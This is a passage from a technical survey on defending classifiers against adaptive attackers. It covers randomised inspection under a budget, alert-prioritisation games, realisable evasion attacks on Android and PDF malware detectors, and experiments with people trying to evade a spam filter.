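If a spammer can choose freely from a fixed set of disguises, some fixed rule does at least as well as any given randomised classifier. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier flags $x$. The defender can turn it into a fixed rule by picking a threshold $t$ and flagging $x$ whenever $p(x)\ge t$. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $p$ among the spammer's disguises. He gets past the randomised classifier with probability $1-m$. He gets past the fixed rule whenever $t$ is above $m$, which happens for a share $1-m$ of all thresholds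 between 0 and 1. False alarms average out in the same way. The fixed rules therefore make as many errors on average as the randomised classifier, so at least one of them makes no more errors than it does.

For filters A and B, there are two such rules. One flags a message if either filter does, and the other only if both do. Suppose ten spammers send "cash winner" with one change, and $h$ honest messages contain exactly one of the two spam words. The first rule makes $h$ errors, all false alarms, and the second makes 10, all missed spam. The even mix makes $5+h/2$ errors, the average of the two, so it never makes fewer than both rules.

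Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) examine this question in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. For noise-based defences, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to replace the random noise with a fixed procedure while keeping the classifier's performance. Mixing classifiers can still help when the defender is restricted to a family, such as linear classifiers, that does not contain the necessary fixed rule. The threshold argument covers only two classes, so it does not directly apply to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

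The argument also assumes that disguising an attack takes no effort and that every successful disguise is worth the same to the attacker. His best choice is then the disguise least likely to be flagged, whatever the threshold, so he loses nothing by not knowing which threshold was drawn. For the password guesser and the card fraudster, however, the best attack depends on the threshold. If they don't know it, they must either attack more weakly than they could have or risk detection. Randomisation can therefore beat every fixed rule in those games, even if the defender may use any classifier.

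The charge in Pinot and colleagues' game has a similar effect. Suppose success is worth 1, changing an input costs $\lambda$, and the best change works half the time. If $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the attacker doesn't bother, but if he knew the threshold he would still attack the half of the time when the change was sure to work. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, he attacks the randomised classifier anyway and succeeds half the time, as often as he would on average if he knew the threshold. The defender's score still improves, but only because the money the attacker wastes on failed attempts counts as the defender's gain.

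Meunier and colleagues' main theorem is that the defender can get as close as he likes to the same error rate whether he moves first or second, provided both sides can randomise and the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. The theorem does not imply that the best randomised classifier beats the best fixed one. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the underlying equilibrium result to a related game.

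### Repeated attempts and unequal treatment

These games usually give the attacker one attempt. If a message gets through half the time and the defender makes a new draw for each copy, a spammer who sends three copies has an 87.5% chance that at least one arrives. The card fraudster who tries €700 payments with a 10% chance each needs ten attempts on average. If a blocked payment has no further consequences, he eventually gets the full €700, so the €70 limit holds only per attempt. The limit works much better if the bank cancels the card after the first blocked payment. Lisý and colleagues include such a penalty, the loss of the attacker's network address, and find that a high enough penalty makes the attacker stop altogether.

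The defender can also prevent resending from working by deriving the draw from the message and a secret key, so that the same message always gets the same answer. But the spammer can get a new draw by changing an unimportant word. Fixing the draw for each sender would stop this too, but each sender would then face an ordinary fixed classifier and could learn about it through queries.

Random decisions also treat identical inputs differently. Suppose a school sends 200 parents a prize announcement that contains "winner" but not "cash". If the system chooses filter A or B with equal probability for each copy, about 100 copies are delivered. A bank using Roussillon and Loiseau's rule might block one customer's €140 payment and accept an identical one from another, and it could give neither customer a reason for the difference. A keyed draw would treat identical messages alike, but two messages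 that differ by one irrelevant word could still get different answers. The unfairness matters less if the draw only selects inputs for a person to inspect, because a benign input is then only delayed. In that case, the probabilities must also fit the inspectors' limited time.

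## Deciding at random what to inspect under a limited budget

Suppose a security team receives equal numbers of two types of input, A and B, and has enough staff to inspect half of all inputs. A successful attack gains the attacker 10 if it is type A and 6 if it is type B, and an attack always fails if the team inspects it. If the team inspects every A and no B, the attacker sends B and gains 6. If the team instead inspects each A with probability 0.625 and each B with probability 0.375, its workload is the same, but the attacker's expected gain falls to 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 from A and 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 from B. No other split leaves the attacker with less, because inspecting either type less often raises the expected gain from that type above 3.75.

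The best split depends on the budget. A team that can inspect only 10% of the traffic should use all of that capacity on A, which covers a fifth of A and leaves the attacker 8. Inspecting B becomes worthwhile only above 20% capacity, the point at which A is worth no more to the attacker than B.

A limited budget is itself a reason to randomise. If an attacker can choose freely among equally valuable disguises, some fixed rule usually does as well as a random one, but it may require too many inspections. If disguises A and B are each worth 10 to the attacker, inspecting a random half of each leaves him 5 on average. A fixed rule that inspects only A or only B leaves him 10, because he can use the other, and a fixed rule that stops him would have to inspect everything.

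The team also has to decide how to make the draw. If 80 inputs of each type arrive in a day, picking 50 A's and 30 B's at random gives the right probabilities and exactly 80 inspections. If the team instead makes a separate draw for each input, the number of inspections varies and exceeds 86 on about one day in seven.

### Prediction first, decisions second

With thousands of possible inputs, the team needs a method to find these probabilities. Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, propose splitting the work into two tasks. The first is to learn from past data what attackers prefer to send. The second is to optimise the probability of inspecting each input, given the budget and the attackers' response. SMA, Li and Vorobeychik's game from the previous year, combines the two tasks by training a single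 classifier that always gives the same answer for a given input.

In *Cyber Games*, a talk at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Vorobeychik (2013) set out an earlier version of the model. An ordinary learner such as naive Bayes estimates $p(x)$, the probability that an input with feature vector $x$ is malicious. The optimisation sets $q(x)$, the probability of inspecting or blocking that input. The defender can therefore replace the learner without changing the rest of the method.

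An attacker who would ideally send $x$ can send $x'$ instead. His expected utility is

$$V(x)\,Q(x,x')\,\big(1-q(x')\big),\qquad Q(x,x')=e^{-\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

$V(x)$ is the value to the attacker of a successful attack with his ideal input, and $Q$ is the fraction of that value he keeps after disguising the attack. Every input serves him equally well if $\lambda=0$, while only his ideal input is useful if $\lambda$ is very large. In the opening example, the attacker's ideal input is A, with $V=10$. B differs from A by one feature and $\lambda$ is about 0.51, so the disguised attack keeps 60% of its value.

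Suppose the team inspects a spammer's ideal message with probability 0.8, a version with one changed word with probability 0.5, and a version with two changed words with probability 0. With $V=10$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the three messages are worth 2.0, 3.0 and 3.7 to him, so he changes two words. With $\lambda=1$, they are worth 2.0, 1.8 and 1.4, so he sends the original despite the inspections.

Vorobeychik distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Static attackers reuse existing tools and templates and always send $x$. Dynamic attackers choose the best $x'$. Their shares are $P_S$ and $P_A$, and their expected gains are

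$$v_S(x;q)=V(x)\big(1-q(x)\big),\qquad v_A(x;q)=\max_{x'}V(x)\,Q(x,x')\big(1-q(x')\big).$$

The defender maximises

$$U_D=\sum_{x\in X}\Big[(1-q(x))\,G(x)\,(1-p(x))-p(x)\big(P_S\,v_S(x;q)+P_A\,v_A(x;q)\big)\Big]$$

subject to $0\le q(x)\le 1$ and the budget constraint

$$\sum_{x\in X}q(x)\le c\,|X|.$$

$G(x)$ is the value of letting a benign input through, and $c$ is the share of inputs that the defender can inspect. The formula treats a benign input as lost if the defender inspects it. This is right for a filter that blocks mail, but if a person reviews the message and then delivers it, inspection only delays it, so $G$ should be smaller.

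The budget constraint counts each feature vector in $X$ once. If $X$ is a sample or a batch of real traffic, this gives the expected number of inspections, but if $X$ contains every possible feature vector, rare inputs count as much as common ones. The constraint also uses the traffic as it was before attackers changed their inputs. This matters little if attacks are rare, but if they are common and attackers switch to inputs with a low $q$, the team will have some inspection capacity left over.

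### When a ranked list is enough

Many security teams inspect the inputs with the highest estimated probability of being malicious. Vorobeychik shows that this is optimal if all attackers are static. Inspecting $x$ then prevents an expected loss of $p(x)V(x)$ and sacrifices $(1-p(x))G(x)$. If $V=9$ and $G=1$ for every input, inspection is worthwhile when $p(x)$ is above 10%. If the budget does not cover all such inputs, the defender inspects those with the highest $p(x)$.

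Ranking by $p(x)$ alone is correct only if $V$ and $G$ are the same for every input. Suppose $G=1$, a small payment has $p=0.5$ and $V=2$, and a large one has $p=0.3$ and $V=10$. Inspecting the small payment gains $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, while inspecting the large one gains $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 1 = 2.3$.

Randomising can be worthwhile, but only if enough attackers are dynamic. In the opening example, suppose some attackers are static and always send A, while the rest are dynamic and choose whichever type gains them more. If more than 37.5% of attackers are static, the team should inspect every A. The dynamic attackers then gain 6 each, but all the static ones are stopped. With equal numbers of static and dynamic attackers, attackers gain 3 on average, compared with 3.75 under the randomised rule. A team that randomises to deter a few dynamic attackers may therefore let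 through more attacks from static ones.

### Why the program becomes too large

The maximum in $v_A$ makes the problem look difficult, but the defender can replace it with one linear constraint for each possible disguise:

$$v_A(x)\;\ge\;V(x)\,Q(x,x')\,\big(1-q(x')\big)\quad\text{for every }x'.$$

A larger $v_A(x)$ lowers the defender's utility, so the optimisation makes it as small as the constraints allow, and that minimum is the attacker's best gain. The resulting linear program doesn't need the yes/no variables of SMA because an attacker's gain here counts directly as the defender's loss.

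The program is difficult to solve because of its size. With $n$ yes/no features there are $2^n$ feature vectors, each with its own variables $q(x)$ and $v_A(x)$, and $4^n$ pairs of an ideal input and a disguise. Ten features give 2,048 variables and about a million disguise constraints, while thirty give about two billion variables and $10^{18}$ constraints.

Vorobeychik's version reduces $X$ to a sample or a batch of inputs. A thousand inputs need only a million disguise constraints, but the solution gives no inspection probability for inputs outside the sample, and an attacker can easily write a message that isn't in it. Vorobeychik called the assumption of a finite or sampled $X$ problematic and proposed looking for a formula to approximate $q$ for every input.

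### Writing the inspection rule with parity functions

Li and Vorobeychik's 2015 method represents $q$ in a compact parity basis. A parity function depends only on whether an input contains an even or odd number of the features in some set $S$:

$$\chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i},$$

which is +1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. The inspection probability is a weighted sum of such functions,

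$$q(x)=\sum_{S}\alpha_S\,\chi_S(x).$$

For example, suppose a team wants to inspect 40% of messages that contain exactly one of the words "cash" and "winner", 80% of those that contain both, and no others. The rule is $q=0.4-0.2\,\chi_{\text{cash}}-0.2\,\chi_{\text{winner}}$.

| Message contains | $\chi_{\text{cash}}$ | $\chi_{\text{winner}}$ | Inspection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | +1 | +1 | 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
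| only "cash" | −1 | +1 | 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| only "winner" | +1 | −1 | 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| both words | −1 | −1 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 |

These three weights are enough even if the filter checks for 30 words, because the other 28 don't affect the rule. If the team inspected only messages with both words, it would also need the parity function of the pair: $q=0.2-0.2\,\chi_{\text{cash}}-0.2\,\chi_{\text{winner}}+0.2\,\chi_{\text{cash, winner}}$. In general, a rule that depends on $k$ features needs at most $2^k$ parity functions.

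Any function of yes/no features can be written exactly in this form, but it may need all $2^n$ parity functions. The worst case is a rule that singles out one feature vector, because every parity function then has a tiny weight of equal magnitude. A compact basis therefore suits rules that depend on a few features or simple combinations of them.

The defender has to choose which functions to keep. If $q$ is known, the weight of $\chi_S$ is the average of $q(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all possible feature vectors, and 10,000 random vectors are enough to estimate it with a standard error of at most 0.01. But the defender is solving the program to find the best $q$. The defender can instead solve the program for a small sample, estimate the weights from that solution, keep the functions with the largest weights, and then optimise their weights on the full problem. Checking every possible set of features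 would still take too long, but with 30 words, limiting the sets to at most three words leaves 4,526 functions to try.

The problem remains a linear program, because $q(x)$ is linear in the weights. The budget constraint is also simpler if all feature vectors are equally common. Every parity function except the constant one then averages to zero, so the constant weight is the average inspection rate, 0.4 in the table. For real mail, the defender has to estimate the average rate from a sample.

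### Adding the attacks that matter

The parity basis reduces the number of variables, but each attacker still has $2^n$ possible disguises. Li and Vorobeychik handle these by constraint generation, as in SMA. After each solution, they search for every attacker's best disguise against the current rule. If that disguise is worth more to him than the current $v_A(x)$, they add its constraint to the program.

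Leaving out a disguise can only lead to underestimating the attacker's gain and overestimating the defender's utility. So if the search is exact and each $q(x)$ stays between 0 and 1, the loop ends with the best rule that the chosen parity functions can express. SMA does not have this guarantee.

The defender needs another search to keep the probabilities valid. If the defender adds $-0.1\,\chi_{\text{meeting}}$ to the rule in the table, a message with none of the three words gets an inspection probability of −0.1. The program must exclude such values for every possible input, not only for those in the training data.

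The attacker's best response can also be hard to find. Changing one word reverses the sign of every parity function that includes it, so the effect depends on which other words are present. A search that changes one word at a time, like RAD's, can therefore miss the best disguise, which makes the program underestimate the attacker's gain.

Li and Vorobeychik describe the resulting decisions as near-optimal and report that extensive experiments support the method. Vorobeychik's 2013 results give some idea of the possible gain, but they come from the earlier version without the parity basis.

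### Results on four years of spam

Vorobeychik used the TREC email collections from 2005 to 2008, with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. He trained on the 2005 mail and tested on all four years. Using $q(x)$ improved on the baseline by 10% to 20%. The spammers in these collections were not responding to his filter, so the result concerns ordinary changes in spam over time.

In a second experiment, he simulated attackers who maximised their utility. The method improved on the alternatives by nearly 100% in some cases, even with naive Bayes as the learner. The test favoured the method, because the simulated attackers behaved as the optimisation assumed.

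He therefore also tested what happens when the assumptions are wrong. Errors of about 30% in the attacker model's parameters had almost no effect, and neither did changing the rate at which a disguise loses value from exponential to polynomial. The two rates differ substantially for an attacker willing to alter many features. With $\lambda=1$, five changes leave 0.7% of an attack's value under the exponential formula, but 17% under a polynomial one such as $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of changes. But the attackers in these tests still knew $q$ and preferred inputs close to their ideal ones, so the tests did not cover an attacker who can, for example, replace every word with a synonym without the attack losing any value.

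### What past attacks reveal

The method relies on revealed preference, which means inferring that an attacker prefers $x$ because he used it in the past. This inference works if he was free to send something else. If an earlier defence influenced his choice, a new defence based on the data may assume the wrong preferences.

In the opening example, suppose the team has always inspected every A. All the attacks it has recorded are then of type B, so the learner predicts that attackers want B and that A is safe. If the team moves all its inspectors to B, the attackers return to A and gain 10 instead of 6. To avoid this, the defender needs data from before inspections began, or an estimate of what attackers would gain from inputs they currently avoid.

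Attackers can gain more when the defender doesn't know their objective, the situation that Roussillon and Loiseau study. If half of the attackers value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half the reverse, the team cannot bring their average gain below 5, however it splits its inspections. If the team knew that all of them valued A at 10 and B at 6, it could hold the average to 3.75.

### What attackers know about the inspections

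The model also assumes that dynamic attackers know $q(x)$, and Vorobeychik listed relaxing this assumption as future work. An outsider who can see which of his inputs the team inspects needs about 100 attempts to estimate one inspection rate to within ten percentage points. If the penalty for being caught is high, he may never learn it. Designing for an attacker who knows the rates is still fairly safe. With rates of 0.625 and 0.375, his expected gain is 3.75 from either type, so learning the rates doesn't help him.

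Sandia's researchers wanted to test such assumptions on people. *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2016) describes a plan to have participants with experience in red-teaming (simulating attacks) try to get around an intrusion detection system. The researchers would then learn a model of the participants' behaviour and check whether models of attackers agreed with the available data. A later report of the same title, by Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues, also lists user studies among the project's methods. Such data could replace the assumed $Q$ with a measured one, though study participants do not face the same penalties or rewards as real intruders.

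### Features and inspectors

Parity functions require yes/no features, so a bank that wants to use payment amounts must convert them into features such as "above €100" and "above €500". The attacker's search must then exclude impossible combinations, such as a payment that is above €500 but not above €100. The distance in $Q$ also penalises the attacker too much for swapping equivalent words.

Finally, the factor $1-q(x')$ is correct only if inspectors catch every attack they inspect. If they catch only 80% of them, the best inspection rates in the opening example become 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, and the attacker's expected gain rises from 3.75 to 4.5.

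### Alerts, audits and penalties

Randomised inspection predates this method. Lisý and colleagues cite earlier models of intrusion detection in which the defender can decide at random whether to check an incident by hand. According to Vorobeychik, Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service were using game-theoretic systems to protect physical targets by 2013.

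Later work applied similar games to alerts, the warnings from monitoring software. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) concerns database auditing, where most alerts come from routine work and an auditor can check only some of them. The software sorts alerts into types, and the auditor chooses how to prioritise them within a budget. Several possible attackers then decide which violation to commit, if any, by weighing the gain against the chance and consequences of detection.

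Penalties can do much to deter attacks in such a game. If the penalty for being caught in the opening example is 2, the best inspection rates are 60% for A and 40% for B, and the attacker's expected gain falls from 3.75 to 2.8. If the penalty is 8, inspecting 56% of A and 44% of B makes both attacks unprofitable. The possible penalty depends on the attacker. A hospital can dismiss an employee who reads patient records without permission, but a spammer abroad may lose only an email account.

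*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) compares several ways of modelling the auditor's choice. GAIN, by Laszka and colleagues, was the first game-theoretic model of alert prioritisation. In it, the defender investigates all alerts of one type before starting on the next. Suppose 100 alerts each of types A and B arrive every day, and the team can investigate 100 in total. If A always comes first, the team never reaches B. Drawing the order at random each day, with A first 62.5% of the time, gives the rates from the opening example.

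A later model by Yan and colleagues, called RIO, instead lets the defender limit the budget for each type of alert. A limit of 62 on A would leave 38 investigations for B every day. But in both models the defender chooses the policy before seeing how many alerts have arrived. The Cyber-alert Allocation Game assumes that both sides know the number of false alerts in advance. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* rejects this assumption as unrealistic because false alerts are unpredictable.

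### Queues that an attacker can fill

All three models also cover only a single period, but in practice alerts can pile up from one period to the next. Suppose a team can inspect 50 alerts an hour and normally receives 40. If an attacker triggers 200 harmless alerts at once, an alert about an actual attack that arrives just after them waits four hours in a first-come, first-served queue, and the team needs 20 hours to clear the backlog.

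Attackers have exploited limited capacity in this way. In Vorobeychik's account, machines infected with the Conficker worm generated 250 new domain names a day, any of which could supply further malicious code, and defenders blocked them all. The worm's creators then raised the number to 50,000, so blocking 250 names a day would have covered only 0.5% of them.

*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models the inspection of cyber alerts as a repeated contest built on a queue. Each side has a budget and sees only signals of what the other is doing, and the paper analyses how the two budgets interact. An earlier game by Dunstatter and Tahsini also covered many periods but assumed that both sides had complete information, so standard methods could solve it by working out the best choice for each state of the system.

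*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* uses adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a defence policy improves by trial and error against an attacker who also learns. This method can account for backlogs and changing numbers of alerts, which the single-period models leave out. However, the policy is trained only against attacks that the simulated attacker discovered. Li and Vorobeychik's linear program covers a much simpler situation, but if its search for the best response is exact, an attacker cannot gain more than the program predicts by using any disguise the model allows.

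## Whether hardening holds against attacks that must work in practice

Most of the simulated attackers described so far edit a feature vector directly, which researchers call a feature-space attack. A real attacker edits an email, a program or a series of payments, and software then computes the vector from that. This is called a problem-space or realisable attack. The difference matters because features depend on one another. Suppose a fraud screen records the number of payments, their average and their total. A fraudster who makes 10 payments averaging €50 has a total of €500. A simulated attack might lower the total to €300 without changing the other two features, but no real set of payments could produce that vector.

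If a feature-space model allows impossible changes, the defender may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can make. The hardened classifier may also have weaknesses that no test within the model can find, if the model rules out changes that are possible. Measuring changes by distance can cause both errors. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill a program with instructions that do nothing, which moves the feature vector a long way, while removing a single JavaScript tag can stop the malware from working.

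### What a realisable attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for such attacks.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | the attacker can make the change to the object itself | he can add code to an app but can't safely remove any |
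| Preserved semantics | the altered object still does its job | the malware still steals passwords |
| Plausibility | the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | the email doesn't end in a list of random words |
| Robustness to preprocessing | the change survives any cleaning before classification | a tool that deletes unused permissions doesn't undo it |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the second condition means passing a chosen set of tests.

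A change to a real object usually alters more features than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended ones side-effect features. If $x$ is the original feature vector and $\delta$ the intended change, the altered object's feature vector is $x+\delta+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the unintended change.

Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 0.9, and a simulated attack adds one feature with a weight of −1. The score falls to −0.1 and the app passes. To add that feature to the real app, the attacker has to insert code, along with whatever it needs to be valid. If this adds two more features, with weights of +0.3 and −0.1, the score is 0.1 and the detector still flags the app. Other code might have side effects that lower the score further. The attacker usually can't calculate the side effects exactly in advance, so he has to make the change and check the result.

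Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realisable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose. A proof that no feature-space attack exists therefore also rules out real ones, as long as it covers every feature vector that the attacker could produce. Many certificates don't cover all of these vectors. For example, a proof that no L-infinity change of up to 0.1 evades a tree ensemble doesn't cover an attacker who adds code and switches features from 0 to 1.

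An attacker can always turn a feature-space attack into a realisable one if he knows how to give the features any permitted values without side effects. He can do this with the pixels of a digital image, but rarely with software.

### A hardened Android detector

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their own realisable attack on Drebin, the Android malware detector, and on Sec-SVM, its hardened version with capped weights. The attack copies code from benign apps into parts of a malicious app that never run, so the malware behaves as before. The attacker knows the classifier and its weights, and chooses pieces of code by their total effect on the score, including estimated side effects.

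The data contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. The attack was tested against an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM. For both, it produced an evasive version of every detected malicious app that the software could process, usually within minutes. It still succeeded every time when it had to push the score well into the range of benign apps. Evading Sec-SVM took more added features, as intended.

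Sec-SVM's caps still limit how much each changed feature can lower the score, but they protect the classifier only if changing many features is hard. An attacker can add many features at once by copying in one piece of code. Demontis and colleagues measured robustness by the number of changed features, which is a poor measure of this attacker's effort.

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the program-analysis software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues blame the crashes on the research prototype, but an attacker using the same tool would have disguised a smaller share of his malware. The researchers also checked only that the altered apps installed and started on an emulator, and didn't test every function. The added code never runs, which is a stronger reason to think that the malware still works.

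### Retraining a PDF detector on simulated or real evasions

Retraining can use either kind of attack, because a loop such as RAD accepts any procedure that returns altered inputs. In the 2019 version of their study, Tong and colleagues compared the two on four detectors of malicious PDF files. All four were SVMs with a Gaussian kernel:

- SL2013 uses 6,087 yes/no features. Each records whether a file contains a particular structural path, the chain of references that leads to an object in the file.
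- Hidost is a later version that merges similar paths, which leaves 961 features.
- PDFRate-R uses 135 numerical features of the file's content and metadata, such as counts of keywords.
- PDFRate-B reduces each of these to whether the value is zero or not.

The real evasions came from EvadeML, a tool that makes random changes to a malicious file, keeps the most promising versions and changes them again. It runs each version in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check whether the file still does harm. It needs no access to the detector beyond its scores. Because the search is slow, Tong and colleagues retrained on evasions of just 40 malicious files.

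The simulated attacker used RAD's coordinate greedy search. In most of the experiments, the penalty for each changed yes/no feature was 0.005, so changing 100 of them was worthwhile if it lowered the score by more than 0.5.

Tong and colleagues then tested each finished detector by running EvadeML again, starting from 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of these files for which EvadeML found no evasion.

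| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated attacks | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training against simulated attacks was enough to protect the detectors based on content, but about a third of the files could still evade those based on structure. Simply converting PDFRate's numeric features to yes/no values stopped EvadeML completely, which surprised Tong and colleagues. This is probably because raising a keyword count from 5 to 50 no longer changes the feature's value.

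Retraining on simulated attacks also made the detectors worse at low false-alarm rates. After this retraining, Hidost detected significantly less malware when it could wrongly flag fewer than 1% of benign files. Retraining on EvadeML caused no such loss. One probable cause is that the simulated attacker could remove the parts of a file that make it harmful, so the detector had to learn to treat vectors typical of benign files as malicious.

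### Features that the malware needs

Tong and colleagues' remedy is to forbid the simulated attacker from changing conserved features, which are features that he can't change on their own without breaking the malware. They find them for SL2013 by experiment:

1. Delete each object from a malicious file in turn and run the rest in the sandbox. If the file still does harm, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
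2. Replace each of the remaining objects with one from a benign file, and rule out its feature if the file still does harm.
3. Combine the results for all the files. Drop a feature, and any that depend on it, if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential.

For example, a feature that was essential in 10 files stays on the list if it was dispensable in 25 others, but not if it was dispensable in 30.

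The procedure found 8 conserved features for SL2013. From these, Tong and colleagues derived 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. Some concern JavaScript, and others are parts that the file needs for a script to run. Keeping these features fixed raised SL2013's result from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It also recovered much of the detection lost at low false-alarm rates.

Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used an L1 penalty to reduce a linear SVM for SL2013 to 8 features, only 3 were conserved. To include all 8 conserved features, they had to let it keep 510 features in total. A feature that is essential to malware hardly helps to identify it if the feature is equally common in harmless files. Conversely, a missing author's name may be typical of malware only because attackers didn't bother to add one.

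For the same reason, conserved features make a poor detector by themselves. An SVM that used only SL2013's 8 conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware when its threshold was set to flag 4% of benign files.

The list of conserved features also has to be reasonably complete. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013 resisted EvadeML on all 100 files, but Hidost resisted it on only 53, compared with 70 when no features were fixed. And because the procedure tests one object at a time, it may count a feature as conserved even though the attacker could achieve the same effect another way, as when a spammer replaces "cash" with "money".

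### Attacks that were not part of the training

EvadeML supplied both the training examples and the test for the detectors in the last column. Tong and colleagues therefore tried five other attacks, and the ranking changed.

One of them, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose features to add. It succeeded every time against most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML, but never against those retrained on simulated attacks with conserved features. MalGAN produces feature vectors rather than actual files, but Tong and colleagues count it as realisable because adding objects to a PDF is easy.

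Another attack exploited a fault in how PDFRate's software reads files, which hid the conserved features from the detector. A classifier that used only those features failed completely. PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML resisted only 30% of the attacks, while PDFRate-B retrained with conserved features still resisted 98%. A third attack hid malicious content in a benign file, using structural paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. It defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML and was partly effective against those retrained with conserved features.

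A classifier trained on examples from one attack tool evidently learns to recognise patterns typical of that tool. A simulated attacker can try any combination of features that lowers the score, including combinations EvadeML rarely produces. The results favour training against a broad feature-space model with a few well-chosen constraints over training against a single real attack, at least for these detectors.

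### Text, botnets and Windows malware

Realistic examples also take much longer to produce than unrealistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether unrealistic examples can replace realistic ones. They used seven datasets from three domains, hardened each classifier with the same number of realistic or unrealistic examples, and then ran the realistic attack against it. The times are averages per example.

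| Domain | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Benefit of training on unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | projected gradient descent, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | as good as realistic examples |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.70 s | limited |
| Windows malware | projected gradient descent, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | little or none |

FENCE changes traffic features while keeping the relations between them valid, TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and AIMED alters the program file itself. Generating 10,000 malware examples would take 20 seconds with the unrealistic attack and more than five days with AIMED. The unrealistic attack saves the most time on malware, but malware is also the only domain where it hardly helps. For text and malware, generating more unrealistic examples didn't make hardening with them as effective as hardening with realistic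 ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by the direction and length of the changes. They measure whether the two attacks move an input in similar directions, and how far each moves it by a ratio they call aggressiveness:

$$\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the altered input, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the classifier correctly assigns to the attacker's target class. If that example is 4 units away and the attack moves the input by 1 unit, the ratio is 0.25.

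For botnets, the two attacks moved inputs in similar directions and about equally far. For malware, the unrealistic attack moved inputs in different directions and made much smaller changes, so the classifier never trained on anything like AIMED's output. This may also be why conserved features helped the PDF detectors, since holding those features fixed stops the simulated attacker from making changes that a real attacker could not make.

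A defender can estimate both quantities from a small batch of realistic attacks before deciding whether examples that are easier to generate are enough. But someone has to build the realistic attack first. For malware, this means finding changes that keep the program working and testing them in an isolated environment.

### People trying to get past a spam filter

All of these attacks are automated. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to edit spam and phishing emails by hand. The participants completed 482 tasks, each giving them 20 attempts to get an email past a naive Bayes filter that checked for 500 words, while keeping it close to the original. They didn't know how the filter worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the message had passed and, if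 so, how similar it was to the original, as a score. Their best score determined their pay, which ranged from $1 to $5.

The filter blocked 77% of all submissions. In some tasks it also reversed its decision at random 10% of the time, and the share blocked rose to 82%. If these figures count the decisions that participants saw, the share $p$ that the filter caught before any reversal satisfies $0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.82$, which gives $p=0.9$. The share that evaded the filter itself would then have fallen from 23% to 10%, so the noise hampered participants more than the five-point rise suggests.

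Ke and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to filters, but warn that it lowers accuracy. Reversing a tenth of their filter's decisions would reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail from about 91% to about 83%. The noise worked partly because participants didn't know about it. Someone who did could have sent the original email every time. Each copy would have had a 10% chance of passing with a perfect score, giving a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 attempts that counted would pass.

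Dyrmishi and colleagues treat synonym replacement as the realistic attack on text and DeepWordBug, which introduces misspellings, as the unrealistic one. For spam, the edits made by participants in Ke and colleagues' study suggest that misspelling is the more realistic attack. Synonyms made up less than 3% of edits, while changes of one or two letters made up more than 45%, though some of these were accidental matches between short words.

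Emails were also harder to disguise if the filter checked for more of their words. This supports Li and Vorobeychik's finding that discarding features can make evasion easier. But the experiment used only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than readers might assume from the number of submissions.

### A model of human behaviour as an attack oracle

Ke and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the participants. For each word that the filter checks, the model predicts whether a person will add or remove it in the next version, using the last two versions, the feedback and the person's background. It also predicts whether the person will replace a deleted word. Without noise, the simulated participants scored 29.9 on average and the real ones 26.9. With noise, the averages were 20.8 and 20.3.

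Li and colleagues used this model as the attack oracle in RAD. They retrained an SVM on the model's edits to Enron emails and tested it on the messages that participants had written. The retrained filter caught clearly more of them than the ordinary one. The test was not fully independent, because the model had learned from the same experiment.

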